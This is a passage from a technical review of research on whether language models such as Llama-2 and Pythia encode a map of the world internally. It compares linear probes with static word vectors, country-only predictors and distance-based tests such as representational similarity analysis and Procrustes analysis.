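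They called this weak evidence that the model had learned location explicitly, because broader categories could have produced the same pattern. If the model has a feature for "in Europe", a probe can learn Europe's coordinates from France, Germany and Spain. When Italy is left out of the training data, the probe will still move it towards Europe without any information about where in Europe it is. Features for language or climate could have the same effect.

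They explained the wrong positions by saying that the probe had memorized how to convert the model's coordinates into human ones. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a flat map in the model. If the vectors were an affine image of the map, converting positions on that image into latitudes and longitudes would take only six numbers, and thousands of places in other countries would be more than enough to determine them. A probe that also uses other directions might still go wrong, but the errors suggest that the vectors are not close to a single flat map.

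The pattern does fit vectors whose similarity fades with distance. In the earlier illustration of a straight road, a town far beyond the last training town appeared much too close to the middle, though on the correct side. Gurnee and Tegmark also conjecture a local scheme, in which the model has a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a combination of the nearest ones.

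Model size made little difference on this test. The errors for countries left out of the probe's training data were 0.170, 0.156 and 0.164 for the 7B, 13B and 70B models, even though R² on ordinary test places rose with model size. Larger models seem to have helped the probe locate places among others it was trained on, but not whole countries it hadn't seen.

The researchers ran the same test on the death dates of historical figures. Leaving out a whole century raised the 70B model's error only from 0.115 to 0.119. This test was probably easier, because a missing century usually has training examples on both sides, while a missing Australia has no near neighbours except New Zealand and some islands.

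The researchers also tried leaving out whole types of place instead of regions. Although the error on the world map rose from 0.113 to 0.147, a probe fitted mostly to towns can still locate landmarks. This is evidence against the model encoding the latitude of cities in one direction and the latitude of lakes in a completely different one.

### What accurate probes leave untested

These experiments show that a linear probe can decode location from Llama-2's hidden states for places it was not fitted to. They don't measure whether distances between the vectors match distances on the ground, or how much of the vectors' variation the places' coordinates explain. Kutluozen and colleagues measured the variation explained by coordinates in three simulated networks. A linear probe scored almost perfectly on all three, but the coordinates explained 99% of the variation in a network trained with a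 strong penalty on its weights, 78% in one trained without the penalty, and about 20% in an untrained one.

Geographers have made a similar complaint. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, argue that predicting coordinates gives only limited insight into how a model's vectors vary over space. They test each of the 4,096 numbers in Mistral-7B's vectors separately for spatial autocorrelation, meaning that neighbouring places have similar values. Neighbouring places should not have similar values if the model stored facts about places without regard to space. The prompts complicate this test because they include the province or state, as in "[placename], [province]", so neighbouring places share some text. The researchers expected this alone to create some similarity.

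Gurnee and Tegmark needed separate experiments on single neurons to address whether the model uses the directions that a probe finds.

### Model size and geographical bias

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, fitted the same kind of probe to many smaller models, including GPT-2, Pythia and BERT, using Gurnee and Tegmark's set of places around the world. Probes on even the smallest models produced a recognisable map, and R² rose with size in every family. But BERT-large, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model three times its size. XLM-R, which was trained on text in many languages, did worse than comparable models, although its training text probably covered more of the world.

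Larger models also have longer vectors, which give a probe more weights. To check whether this explained the improvement, Godey and colleagues doubled the length of each vector by attaching a copy of itself, and the probes did slightly worse. This check can't settle the matter because a copy adds no new directions. A ridge probe on the doubled vectors is equivalent to one on the original vectors with half the penalty on its weights. A more informative check would be to shorten the larger models' vectors to the length of the smaller ones' and see whether the advantage remains.

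The study's main finding is that making the Pythia models larger did not clearly reduce bias. The average error fell on every continent, but the gaps between continents did not shrink significantly. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if all countries have the same error and close to 1 if a few countries have nearly all of it, rose with model size. It can rise even when predictions improve for every country. For example, if the errors of two countries fell from 100 and 300 to 20 and 100, the Gini coefficient would rise from 0.25 to 0.33 because the more accurate country improved proportionally more.

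For Pythia-1B, errors were largest in Oceania, South Asia and South America. They were smaller for countries named more often in a sample of the training text, though this correlation was mild and not statistically significant for the smallest model. A place's population made no difference.

Some of the bias may come from the probe rather than the model. A penalty on large weights pulls predictions towards the average position of the training places, which come from English Wikipedia and overrepresent English-speaking countries. Places far from that average, such as those in Oceania, could have larger errors even if their vectors contained as much information. Godey and colleagues measured squared errors in latitude and longitude, which also exaggerates mistakes near the 180° line.

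### Probes on newer models

Researchers can fit probes only to models whose hidden states they can access, so outside researchers mostly study models that anyone can download. The globe probe that jacob_drori fitted to Llama-3-8B was an early extension of this work to a newer model. Its average error was 860 km, much smaller than the 1,437 km that Konkol and colleagues achieved with static word vectors. But jacob_drori had about 26,000 places to train on and Konkol and colleagues had 124 cities, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the model.

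His selection of places also matters for the country-feature objection. He removed the landmarks that the model assigned to the wrong country, so a model with only country features would have had the right feature for every landmark that remained.

Probing within a single country avoids this problem because every place has the same country feature. Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, did this for the 1,000 largest towns and cities in mainland France and nearby islands. They used Llama, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and fitted each probe to only 100 towns before testing it on the other 900. The area has 96 *départements*, so each probe had about one training town per *département* and could hardly have learned them all separately. It could still have relied on larger regions.

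As with Llama-2, accuracy tended to rise with model size. Storing the models' parameters in 4 bits each instead of 16, a common way to save memory, consistently lowered accuracy. Compressed models with 70 or 72 billion parameters did no better than uncompressed ones with 7 or 14 billion. Comparing models of different sizes can therefore be misleading unless they all use the same precision.

Unlike Gurnee and Tegmark, Decoupes and Guille found that the prompt mattered. Probes were consistently more accurate when the town's name was part of a question about its location than when it stood alone. One possible reason is that Decoupes and Guille probed the last layer, where the model prepares its next word, rather than a middle one. Another is that a name on its own can be ambiguous, since "Nice" or "Tours" may not refer to a town.

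They also found that Llama models fine-tuned to follow instructions gave worse results than the original versions. The fine-tuning may have weakened the geographical information or left it intact in a form that a linear probe can't read. They note that distinguishing between these possibilities would require a nonlinear probe.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied the more recent models gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. They trained the models on text from Airbnb listings to describe the surroundings of a location in Los Angeles or London, then fitted nonlinear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the hidden states. The probes were less accurate on the original models than on the trained ones. When they grouped locations in Los Angeles by the similarity of the original models' hidden states,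 the groups were scattered almost at random over the city.

This is consistent with the poor results for New York, but the test was different. Chu and colleagues gave the models a location rather than a place name, so a probe could succeed by recovering what was already in the input. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether newer models have learned where a city's named streets and buildings are.

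## Evidence from control comparisons with static word vectors and country labels

Llama-2-7B's R² of 0.88 on the world map is evidence of an internal map only if vectors without one would score much lower. To test this, researchers have fitted the same kinds of probe to shuffled labels and to static word vectors. They have also compared the results with a predictor that uses only each place's country.

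### What shuffled labels can rule out

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. They tested probes that predict each word's part of speech, from 45 categories, using the internal vectors of ELMo, an early language model. In their control task, every word is assigned a random category and keeps it wherever it occurs, so *dog* might always count as a preposition. These assignments are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and remembering its category. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

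A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real categories and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's score on the real categories is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, even though it is nearly the same as the linear probe's.

Most words in a test sentence also occur in the training sentences, but a geographic probe's list of cities contains each city only once. A probe that had memorized shuffled coordinates for Paris and Berlin would be no better at predicting the shuffled coordinates of Rome. When researchers score a probe on new places, the control therefore mainly shows how large the errors are if the vectors and labels are unrelated. The control error was about 6,900 km for the linear probes that Liétard and colleagues fitted to cities. A probe that does much better must be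 using some real connection between vectors and positions.

The vectors may encode something much simpler than a map, such as each place's country. A probe can reach an R² of about 0.96 on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places from country alone. A control with shuffled coordinates wouldn't rule this out, because shuffling also breaks the link between country and position, and the control would score about 0.

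*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, usually interprets such a gap as evidence that the vectors genuinely encode the property. In this example, they encode the country, and the probe learns the countries' positions from the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) doubts the control for a different reason. One of its probes looked unselective because it scored 74% on random categories, but the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels is always due to the probe alone.

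Shuffling labels less thoroughly can test whether a probe relies on a simpler signal. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two such controls on hidden states from successive steps of a model's reasoning, where a probe might rely on a state's position in the sequence. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position.

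The first control would assign each country a random point on the globe and give every place in the country that point. If a probe predicted these random points as well as it predicted the countries' real positions, the vectors would identify countries but not encode where they are. The second control would shuffle coordinates among places in the same country. If the probe ordered places within countries no better with the true coordinates than with the shuffled ones, it would have found no geographic information finer than the country.

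### Static vectors in place of hidden states

Barenholtz kept Gurnee and Tegmark's world places, training and test sets, and ridge probe, but replaced the hidden states with static word vectors of 300 numbers. For names with several words, Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark had not compared their models with static word vectors. Liétard and colleagues had already included Word2Vec, which did about as well as the transformers.

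The probe reached an R² of 0.50 with GloVe vectors, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText. To see what information the probe might be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names in GloVe correlated with the places' latitude or longitude. British spellings such as *learnt* and *centred* were more similar to the names of eastern places, *ucla* and *purdue* to those of western places, and *dengue* to those of southern places.

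Word associations may not fully explain these scores. Garg reached 0.61 on essentially the same places using only counts of letter sequences in their names. Many names contain a state, a country or a word from the local language, and both methods can pick these up.

An average of word vectors also can't tell apart two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore turned to Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, so Paris in France and Paris in Texas have different ones. Training adjusts an article's vector to predict the words around links to that article, as well as the articles it shares links with. These vectors exist for 89% of the places. On 5,984 test places from this group, the results were:

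| Vectors | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B, hidden states | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B, hidden states | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 |

The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on R². A probe can therefore score nearly 0.8 on vectors that no network has processed in context, so a score that high isn't by itself evidence that a language model's vectors contain anything more than these do.

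However, the article vectors match Pythia only in R². Pythia's median error was less than half theirs. R² is based on squared errors, so putting a few places on the wrong side of the world can lower it as much as moderate errors everywhere. Pythia must therefore have made more very large errors. Llama-2-7B was ahead on both measures.

The article vectors also had advantages over a transformer. Each one is already tied to the right place, while a transformer has to work out the place from its name. They were trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the list of places. Training on links may also have given them something close to a list of neighbours, since an article about a town often links to its region and to neighbouring towns. Barenholtz acknowledges the first two advantages and presents the vectors as an existence proof rather than a fair comparison.

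Most of the transformers' advantage over static word vectors comes from processing in their layers. When Barenholtz averaged Llama-2-7B's initial token vectors over each name, the R² was 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, close to the scores of ordinary word vectors. By layer 24 it was 0.88 for both. Longer vectors don't explain the advantage, because reducing the hidden states from 4,096 numbers to their 300 largest principal components lowered R² by at most 0.02. The layers might make location easier to decode just by sorting places into the right countries.

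### How far the country alone gets

When Barenholtz predicted each test place's location as the average position of the training places in its country, the R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. No probe on any of the models scored as high, including Gurnee and Tegmark's on Llama-2-70B, which scored 0.911.

The reason is that the variance of a coordinate splits exactly into two parts. With $y_i$ the coordinate of place $i$, $\bar{y}_c$ the average for country $c$, $n_c$ its number of places and $\bar{y}$ the average for the world,

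$$\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2 = \sum_c n_c (\bar{y}_c - \bar{y})^2 + \sum_c \sum_{i \in c} (y_i - \bar{y}_c)^2$$

The first part, the variance between countries, is 96% of the total for latitude and 97% for longitude. The position of places within their countries therefore accounts for only 0.04 of R² in latitude and 0.03 in longitude.

A map could put every country in the right position but rotate each one by 180 degrees, so that Sicily is at the top of Italy and the Alps are at the bottom. Each place's error would be twice its distance from the centre of its country, and its squared error would be four times as large as if the map had put it at that centre. Putting every place at its country's centre leaves 0.04 of the variance in latitude and 0.03 of the variance in longitude unexplained, so the rotated map would still get an R² of $1 - 4 \times 0.04 = 0.84$ for latitude and $1 - 4 \times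 0.03 = 0.88$ for longitude. The probe on Llama-2-7B scored 0.88 on both.

This weakens Liétard and colleagues' case for using coordinates as a global test. Coarse grouping can bring a worldwide R² close to its maximum, even though the target has two dimensions. When R² is above 0.96, a perfect map is almost indistinguishable from a set of country labels.

The country predictor uses the true country of every place and takes the countries' positions from the labels, so it isn't a competing alternative to a language model. Its score shows how little a high R² can distinguish, but not that Llama-2 has only country labels.

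### Order within countries

Barenholtz measured how well the models place locations within countries by subtracting each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates, then correlating the remainders. A predictor based on country alone scores 0 on this measure. Llama-2-7B's correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.20 and 0.12 for Pythia and about 0.05 for GloVe. Within continents, Llama-2's latitude correlation was 0.80, lower than the country-only predictor's 0.92.

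Barenholtz then replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. This erased all differences within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. By subtraction, errors within countries had lowered R² for latitude by about 0.09, whereas putting every place at the predicted centre of its country lowers it by only 0.04. Much of the larger loss probably came from places predicted to be in the wrong country. If a probe puts one Italian town in Argentina, that error can outweigh a good deal of correct ordering within Italy.

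However, these correlations come from a probe fitted to the whole world, and the hidden states may contain more than such a probe extracts. It mainly has to separate countries, because differences between countries account for nearly all the variance. Barenholtz removed everything in the hidden states that could be predicted linearly from the country, then fitted a new probe to the rest. The correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

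R² fell to 0.01 or less in the same experiment, which is the same result as the moderate correlation of 0.55, expressed on a different scale. With country information gone, the probe could have scored at most about 0.04 for latitude, and a correlation of 0.55 explains $0.55^2 \approx 30\%$ of that, or 0.012.

Static vectors account for some of this finer order but leave a good deal of it unexplained. When Barenholtz also removed what GloVe could predict within countries, Llama-2's correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions left them at 0.54 and 0.52.

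Gurnee and Tegmark's results for the United States, which Barenholtz did not reanalyse, also suggest that the worldwide probe understates what Llama-2 has learned. Although all the places are in one country, a probe fitted to them scored 0.80 with the 7B model, compared with 0.46 for spelling alone. However, knowing a place's state could help here as knowing its country does on a world map. Most states are small compared with the whole country, so a predictor that used only the state would probably score above 0.80.

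*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) gives some support to this suspicion. Modell's method searches for the smooth functions of location that a linear formula can best predict from the hidden states, rather than fixing latitude or longitude as the target. For American places in Llama-2-7B, the best function was more predictable than either coordinate. When Modell rotated the leading 32 functions so that each was close to zero over most of the country, many picked out individual states.

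That rotation tends to produce compact patches, and 32 patches covering 48 states would be roughly state-sized anyway, so the result doesn't prove that the model sorts places by state border. It does suggest that the model doesn't use latitude and longitude as its axes. The vectors seem to follow a surface that curves through many dimensions, which could still be an accurate map.

### Leaving out a continent

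In a random split, the probe nearly always has training places from the same country as a test place. Barenholtz therefore also fitted probes to four continents and tested them on the fifth. He did this for each continent in turn and calculated one R² over all the predictions:

| Vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.52 | −0.89 |
| Word2Vec | −0.40 | −0.94 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vectors | −0.03 | −0.68 |
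| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 | −0.64 |

All the scores are negative. When the Americas were missing, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 152°, nearly halfway round the world. When Europe was missing, its median error in latitude was 34°, or about 3,800 km.

Zero is the wrong standard here, however, because it is the score for guessing the average position of all the places, including those on the missing continent. A probe with no information about that continent could only guess the average of the other four, which is further from the missing continent. Using rough average positions for the continents, such as 85° west for the Americas and 145° east for Oceania, this uninformed guess would score about −0.35 for latitude and −0.65 for longitude. The Llama-2 probe did slightly better than that on latitude and about the same on longitude. Llama-2's vectors therefore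 gave the probe almost no usable information about where the missing continent was, whereas GloVe's vectors misled it.

Gurnee and Tegmark got a milder result when they held out countries, and their probes usually placed the missing countries in the right direction. The two studies used different scores, so we can't compare the numbers directly. But a probe trained without Italy still has data from neighbouring France, Austria and Slovenia, while one trained without Europe has nearby data only from North Africa and western Asia.

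Dates show the same contrast more clearly. Barenholtz divided historical figures into five periods by year of death and left out one period at a time. Leaving out 1600–1814 gave Llama-2 a median error of 97 years, about the same as its 101 years over all periods with random splits. Leaving out everything after 1814 gave a median error of 337 years. The probe could date figures who died between the periods it had been fitted to, but it couldn't accurately date those who died after the last one.

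If the vectors were a flat map, a linear probe should be able to continue it. A curved map is different, even a perfect one. Suppose a model represents places on the equator as points on a circle, so that longitude $\lambda$ has the vector $(\cos\lambda, \sin\lambda)$, and we fit a probe for longitude to places between 90° west and 90° east. The best linear formula is

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{4}{\pi}\sin\lambda$$

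in radians, or about 73° times $\sin\lambda$. On the training places its R² is 0.99. But a place at 150° east has the same sine as one at 30° east, so the probe puts it at about 36° east. The circle is an exact copy of the equator, and the probe still misses by 114°.

The continent result therefore counts against a flat map of latitude and longitude, but much less against a globe. A probe for three-dimensional globe coordinates would distinguish the two better. If the vectors contained a perfect globe, such a probe could learn the conversion from four continents and place the fifth correctly. It would also avoid the break in longitude in the Pacific. Pythia's median longitude error for Oceania was 181°, but two places on Earth can differ by at most 180°, so the scoring evidently treated longitude as a straight line. A model with a more distorted map could still fail the test with globe coordinates.

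### A more informative geographic probe

Barenholtz recommends that every probe result come with static vectors for the same items, and that researchers say whether the model's advantage is just finer sorting or a different kind of structure. For geography, several baselines would help with this, all on the same places and the same split:

| Baseline | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Letter sequences in the names | Clues from spelling |
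| An untrained copy of the model | What the input and the network's design supply without learning |
| Static word vectors and article vectors | Fixed associations in text |
| True country's average position | How much of the score sorting by country can explain |
| Each country moved to a random position | Country identity without any arrangement of countries |

An untrained copy of the model can be a surprisingly strong baseline. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, a probe for the coordinates of Manhattan's intersections scored 0.988 on the trained model, but also 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude on a copy with random weights.

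Researchers should report probe scores on a random split and on splits that leave out whole countries and whole continents, with the score of an uninformed guess for each. Fitting probes within one large country, with whole states left out, would show whether the vectors encode more about a place's location than which state it is in.

Researchers should report errors in kilometres along the Earth's surface and give both the median and the mean, since the comparison between Pythia and the article vectors shows how much a single number can leave out. They should calculate the correlation within each country and then average the results, because if they pool all the places, countries as wide as Russia and the United States dominate. Margins of error should come from resampling countries, as Barenholtz's do, because hundreds of places in one country are not independent tests.

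None of these scores measures how much of the vectors' variation is geographic. To measure this, Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reporting reverse prediction as a share of its maximum possible value. Two coordinates can never explain more of the variation than the two largest principal components, so 20% may be a lot for one model and little for another. In one vision model, the positions of objects explained 21% of the variation, which was 35% of the maximum.

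The most direct test would separate a place's location from the associations of its name, as Barenholtz also suggests. Researchers could invent a town and describe it to the model as 300 km north of Turin in one version of a text and 300 km south in another. Each version would use the other direction word elsewhere, so that both contained the same words. Averaged word vectors would then give identical predictions for the two versions. If a probe fitted to real places put the town in Germany for the first version and in the Mediterranean for the second, the difference would have to come from the model's processing of the text.

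## Evidence from comparing whole geometries

A linear probe uses very few of the directions in which a model's vectors vary. To take the others into account, researchers can predict the vectors from coordinates, or compare distances between vectors with distances between places.

### Predicting the vectors from the map

Reverse prediction fits a linear formula $Bx_i + c$ that turns the coordinates $x_i$ of each place into its whole vector $w_i$. With $\bar{w}$ the average vector, the score is

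$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert w_i - Bx_i - c \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert w_i - \bar{w} \rVert^2}$$

The score is 1 if the vectors are an exact affine image of the map, and 0 if the coordinates explain none of the vectors' variation. Under Kutluozen and colleagues' definition, a linear world model with residual level $\sigma^2$ must score at least $1/(1+\sigma^2)$.

They use a simple case to show how far the two directions of prediction can differ. Suppose $k$ of the numbers in each vector are the coordinates themselves, each with a variance of 1. The other $M$ numbers each have a variance of $s^2$ and are uncorrelated with the coordinates. A probe then recovers the coordinates perfectly, but

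$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = \frac{k}{k + s^2 M}$$

In the example of the four towns at the corners of a square, $k = 2$, $M = 1$ and $s^2 = 100$. The reverse score is therefore $2/102$, or about 0.02, even though the probe scores 1.

Their reason for distrusting a probe's accuracy is a theorem about random features. Suppose a network computes $d$ randomly drawn functions $\psi_\omega$ of its input. Suppose also that some weighted average over all the functions it might have drawn equals the coordinate $z$:

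$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\right]$$

A linear probe can approximate this average with the $d$ functions that the network did draw:

$$\hat{z}(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \beta(\omega_i)\,\psi_{\omega_i}(x)$$

This works like an opinion poll, in which a random sample stands in for the whole population. The expected squared error is at most $K^2\,\mathbb{E}[\beta^2]/d$, where $d$ is the number of functions and $K$ is the largest size any of them can reach. Quadrupling the number of functions therefore halves the limit on the typical error. Only the weights $\beta$ depend on the coordinate, so the network needs enough functions but doesn't have to learn any of them.

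Kutluozen and colleagues add two tests. The first, spectral concentration, takes as many of the largest principal components as there are coordinates, rescales them to equal variance, and averages the share of each component's variance that the coordinates explain. For the four towns, the largest component is the third number, and the coordinates explain none of it. The next largest lies entirely in the plane of the map, so the coordinates explain all of it, and the average is 0.5. The second test, transfer, fits a probe under one condition and tries it under another.

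### Simulated networks and vision models

In the simulation with points in a square, the results for networks with 1,024 units show how the scores behave. For the transfer test, the researchers fitted the probe to points near the centre of the square and tested it on points further out.

| Network | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Transfer R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
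| Trained, without the penalty | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The penalty matters because reading a coordinate from a direction with little variation requires large weights. Penalizing large weights pushes the network to use more of its variation for the coordinates.

For networks this wide, only the reverse score clearly separates the untrained network from both trained ones. The untrained network's spectral concentration was 0.16 with 4 units, but both its spectral concentration and its transfer score rose with width.

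The researchers then tested six vision transformers, which turn images into vectors. These are not language models, and the "world" was a set of cartoon scenes in which the researchers chose the positions of four people and two animals. For one of the models, DINOv3-B, a probe recovered the positions with an R² of 0.88, but the positions explained only 18% of the variation in the vectors. For an untrained copy, the figures were 0.33 and 2%. (A better choice of penalty raised the copy's probe score to 0.66.)

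Among three sizes of DINOv3, the probe's R² rose from 0.855 for the smallest to 0.914 for the largest, while the reverse score fell from 0.257 to 0.169. If language models behave the same way, the better probe scores of larger models don't mean their vectors are more like a map.

For the transfer test, the researchers drew the same layouts in two styles, one underwater and one in the Wild West. When they fitted the probe to one style and tested it on the other, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. For the untrained copy, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. Training therefore produced directions for position that still partly work when the style changes.

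On two other sets of images, probes did better on the trained model than on the untrained one, but the trained model had a lower reverse score. The untrained model's vectors varied in only a few directions on these images, which makes a high reverse score easier to reach. Kutluozen and colleagues say their tests apply unchanged to language models, including to published probes for space and time, but leave this to future work.

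### Why a good map can score low

A low reverse score shows that a flat map doesn't dominate the vectors, but a curved one still could. Suppose a model's vectors form a perfect globe and the places they represent are spread evenly over the Earth. Predicting these vectors linearly from latitude and longitude gives a reverse R² of about 0.52, while using three-dimensional globe coordinates gives 1.

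The problem is worse if similarity decreases with distance. In the earlier illustration of a 10,000 km road, a probe placed new towns within 25 km of their true positions, but position explains only about 17% of the variation in those vectors because they follow a curve that bends through many dimensions. No single coordinate could explain more than about 19%, the share that the largest principal component accounts for, so position achieves about nine tenths of the possible score.

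Karkada and colleagues describe models' maps as "curved sheets", and their theory predicts ripples of this kind. Even vectors that contain an accurate map should therefore get low raw reverse scores for geography, so the share of the possible maximum is more informative.

### Two ways to compare distances

*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of comparing distances to the psychologists Shepard and Chipman, who argued in 1970 that the mental representation of a square need not be square, but should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. They used the term second-order isomorphism for such a match between the relations among things and the relations among their representations.

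Representational similarity analysis tests whether a model's internal vectors match real-world geography by computing the rank correlation between two lists of distances, one between the vectors for pairs of places and the other between the places themselves. It fits no parameters, so it can't overfit. Rotation, overall scale and any distortion that leaves the order of the distances unchanged don't affect the result.

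The score also gives every pair of places equal weight. If places were spread evenly over the Earth, only about 0.6% of pairs would be within 1,000 km of each other. The score would therefore depend mostly on long distances, where the vectors are least informative because their similarity has faded. A model could have accurate maps of every region and still get a poor score.

The pairs are not independent either, since one misplaced country affects its distances to all the others. Researchers estimate what chance would produce by shuffling the items' labels and repeating the comparison many times. Cowley and colleagues compared the differences between the language model Gemma 2 2B's vectors for states of water, such as icy and boiling, with the corresponding temperature differences in degrees Celsius. The rank correlation was 0.62, which was well above chance even though shuffled labels gave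 0.31 on average. The shuffled average was that high because two differences that start or end at the same word are similar anyway.

Procrustes analysis is stricter. It rotates, reflects and rescales one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible. If the centred map positions are the columns of $X$, with zeros added for the missing dimensions, and the centred vectors are the columns of $Z$, the share of the vectors' variation that the best fit explains is

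$$\frac{\left(\sum_k \sigma_k\right)^2}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2\, \lVert Z \rVert_F^2}$$

where the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of $ZX^\top$, the numbers that measure how strongly the two sets vary together along matching directions.

If the vectors for the four towns are $(10x, y)$, a map stretched tenfold from west to east, the reverse prediction score is 1, the rank correlation of distances is 0.87, and the Procrustes score is 0.60. Stretching doesn't affect reverse prediction, but it lowers the Procrustes score, and it lowers the rank correlation only where it changes the order of the distances. If the vectors are $(x, y, 10xy)$, the reverse prediction and Procrustes scores are both 0.02 and the rank correlation is −1.

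### Distances between cities and countries

Liétard and colleagues compared the cosine similarity of cities in the same country with that of cities in different countries. The last column below is a rough correction, explained after the table.

| Model | Same country | Different countries | Same country, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| BERT-base | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
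| BERT-large | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.14 |

The transformers seem to distinguish countries much less than Word2Vec does. However, all of a transformer's vectors tend to point in roughly the same direction, which raises every cosine. If we assume that cities in different countries are similar only because of this shared part, removing it leaves a same-country similarity of

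$$\frac{\text{same} - \text{different}}{1 - \text{different}}$$

BERT-large then scores almost the same as Word2Vec. The corrected figures for GPT-2 and RoBERTa-large are unreliable, because a gap of 0.01 could be mostly rounding error. The comparison also tests only whether cities cluster by country, so it would give the same result if the clusters swapped positions.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) ran a fuller test on 100 countries. They used two small transformers, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and took the average position of each country's cities as its location. For each country, they ranked the other 99 by distance on the ground and by distance between vectors, then computed Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of country pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

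The average $\tau$ was between 0.20 and 0.21 for all three measures of vector distance. For a randomly chosen country and two others, the one that is nearer on the map therefore also has the nearer vector roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was statistically significant for 5 of 20 countries, where about one would be expected by chance. The paper reports a "high correlation" for cities in DeBERTa in its introduction, but calls the findings "not highly robust or conclusive" in its results section.

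Chen and colleagues also fitted probes in a new way. A standard probe minimizes squared errors in degrees, which treats 180° east and 180° west as far apart. They minimized the distance along the Earth's surface between the predicted and true positions instead:

$$2r \arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\Delta\varphi}{2} + \cos\varphi\,\cos\hat{\varphi}\,\sin^2\frac{\Delta\lambda}{2}}$$

Here $r$ is the Earth's radius, $\varphi$ and $\hat{\varphi}$ are the true and predicted latitudes, and $\Delta\varphi$ and $\Delta\lambda$ are the errors in latitude and longitude. With GPT-Neo, the new probe's map separated the countries clearly, while the standard probe's map mixed China with Japan.

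The paper takes this as evidence that the model encodes the Earth's geometry as well as the coordinates of places. But the new formula changes only how the researchers choose the probe's weights, and the model's vectors stay the same. The formula measures the distance between a place's predicted and true positions, rather than between two places. The map may be better just because the new formula is a better way to fit the probe.

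### A test on colours

Colour has a known geometry too. In the CIELAB colour space, each colour is a point in three dimensions, and the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared this space with the vectors of three transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used 330 colour samples that 51 people had named, and the 18 most common colour words.

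The researchers put the colour words into simple sentences and used representational similarity analysis to compare distances. BERT's best layer had a $\tau$ of 0.24. A linear probe for the CIELAB coordinates explained 76 percentage points more of the variance than the same probe fitted to shuffled colours. This looks like the four-town example, where the coordinates are easy to decode but the distances match poorly.

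However, the design of the probe probably explains much of its success. The researchers gave each colour sample a vector by averaging the vectors of the words people used for it, weighted by how often they used each one. All 330 sample vectors are therefore mixtures of the same 18 word vectors. With 18 random vectors in place of the word vectors, a linear probe could still learn from the training samples where "red" and "orange" belong, then place a new sample that people call by both names between them. Shuffling the colours doesn't rule this out, because it also breaks the link between the samples and their names. Country labels create the same problem for a geographic probe.

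The scores fit this explanation. The probe did almost as well on raw co-occurrence statistics (0.70 to 0.72) as on the transformers, and its best score rose only from 0.729 on the smallest BERT to 0.740 on BERT-base. The distance comparison distinguished the models better, with a best $\tau$ of 0.08 for the smallest BERT and 0.16 for BERT-base. But static fastText vectors reached 0.23, about the same as BERT's 0.24.

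Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched the colour space less well. Place names shared with famous people cause similar errors in geography.

### Distances along a curve

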